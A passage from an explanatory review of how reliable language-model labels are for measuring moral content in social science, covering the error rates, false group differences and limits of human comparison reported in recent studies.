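Although the model greatly overstates how common loyalty is, it preserves more of the difference between the forums than the coder does. Detecting that difference reliably (with 80% power at the 5% threshold) would take about 2,300 comments from each forum with the model's labels, about 2,700 with the coder's and about 430 with a perfect annotator's.

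An error rate that differs between the groups is a greater danger. Suppose loyalty is present in 5% of comments in both forums, but people in forum B use more patriotic words, and the model's false alarm rate is 22% there and 17% in forum A. The model will label 20.4% of comments in forum A and 25.2% in forum B as expressing loyalty, a false difference of almost five points. Adding more comments would only make that difference look more certain.

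Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 models label the texts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels produced a significant difference where the human labels did not, produced none where the human labels did, or produced one in the opposite direction.

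| | Wrong conclusions overall | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a result that moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it counts as a wrong conclusion. Errors were most common near the threshold, but they also occurred far from it. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

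Ambiguity is unlikely to be the main cause, because Baumann and colleagues first removed texts on which annotators disagreed, though they couldn't do this for the many tasks with only one human label per text. They also report that the risk of a wrong conclusion had no significant correlation with human agreement. That result is weak, because only five tasks had an alpha below 1 after the filtering, so human agreement varied little across tasks. Good agreement between model and human labels doesn't guarantee sound conclusions. In one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

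One study recommends collecting human labels, and found that using 1,000 of them alone reduced wrong conclusions to about 20%. Nakamura and colleagues see little reason to prefer careful people to capable models. Human labels did better in the first study partly because the 1,000 labels came from the same set that defined the right answer, so the sample could be unrepresentative but every label in it counted as correct. Assuming that human labels are correct is hard to defend for moral content, where trained coders may miss half the cases.

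Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range instead. The lower end counts every ambiguous text as "no" and the upper end counts every one as "yes". They judged 24 of 200 passages from the climate speeches to be ambiguous, and found that reading such passages differently could reverse which countries seemed more inclined to treat climate change as a security threat. This range shows the uncertainty, but it can be too wide to be useful for rare labels. If 5% of comments clearly express purity and another 12% are ambiguous, the share could be anywhere from 5% to 17%.

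None of the 37 tasks in the study of wrong conclusions involves moral foundations or Schwartz values, so the 31% figure can't be applied to them directly. As a precaution, a researcher can still run the final analysis with several models and prompts chosen in advance, and report every result. Baumann and colleagues found that picking among models and prompts afterwards could produce a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

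### How recent the tested models are

| Study | What the models judged | Newest or strongest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Skorski and Landowska (2025) | Moral foundations in English | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5 mini |
| Chetvergov and colleagues (2026) | Schwartz values in Russian | Gemma 4 26B |
| Wu and Piper (2026) | Schwartz values in story morals | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
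| *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (August 2026) | Verdicts and reasons | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 |
| Omar and colleagues (2026) | Verdicts on real-life anecdotes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Nakamura and colleagues (October 2026) | Political content, including moral rhetoric | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 |

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The large comparison on moral foundations is the most relevant to annotation, but its evidence is the oldest, from models of 2024 and 2025. The most recent models appear in studies of verdicts and political texts.

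Newer models will probably make fewer plain mistakes, such as taking a joke literally. It is harder to predict whether they will be less inclined to add labels, because that also depends on how much evidence a model needs before it applies one. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, moving from Llama's 8-billion-parameter model to the 70-billion one reduced wrong conclusions only from 37% to 32%. When specialists are evenly divided on a text, no model can agree with more than half of them, however well it reads.
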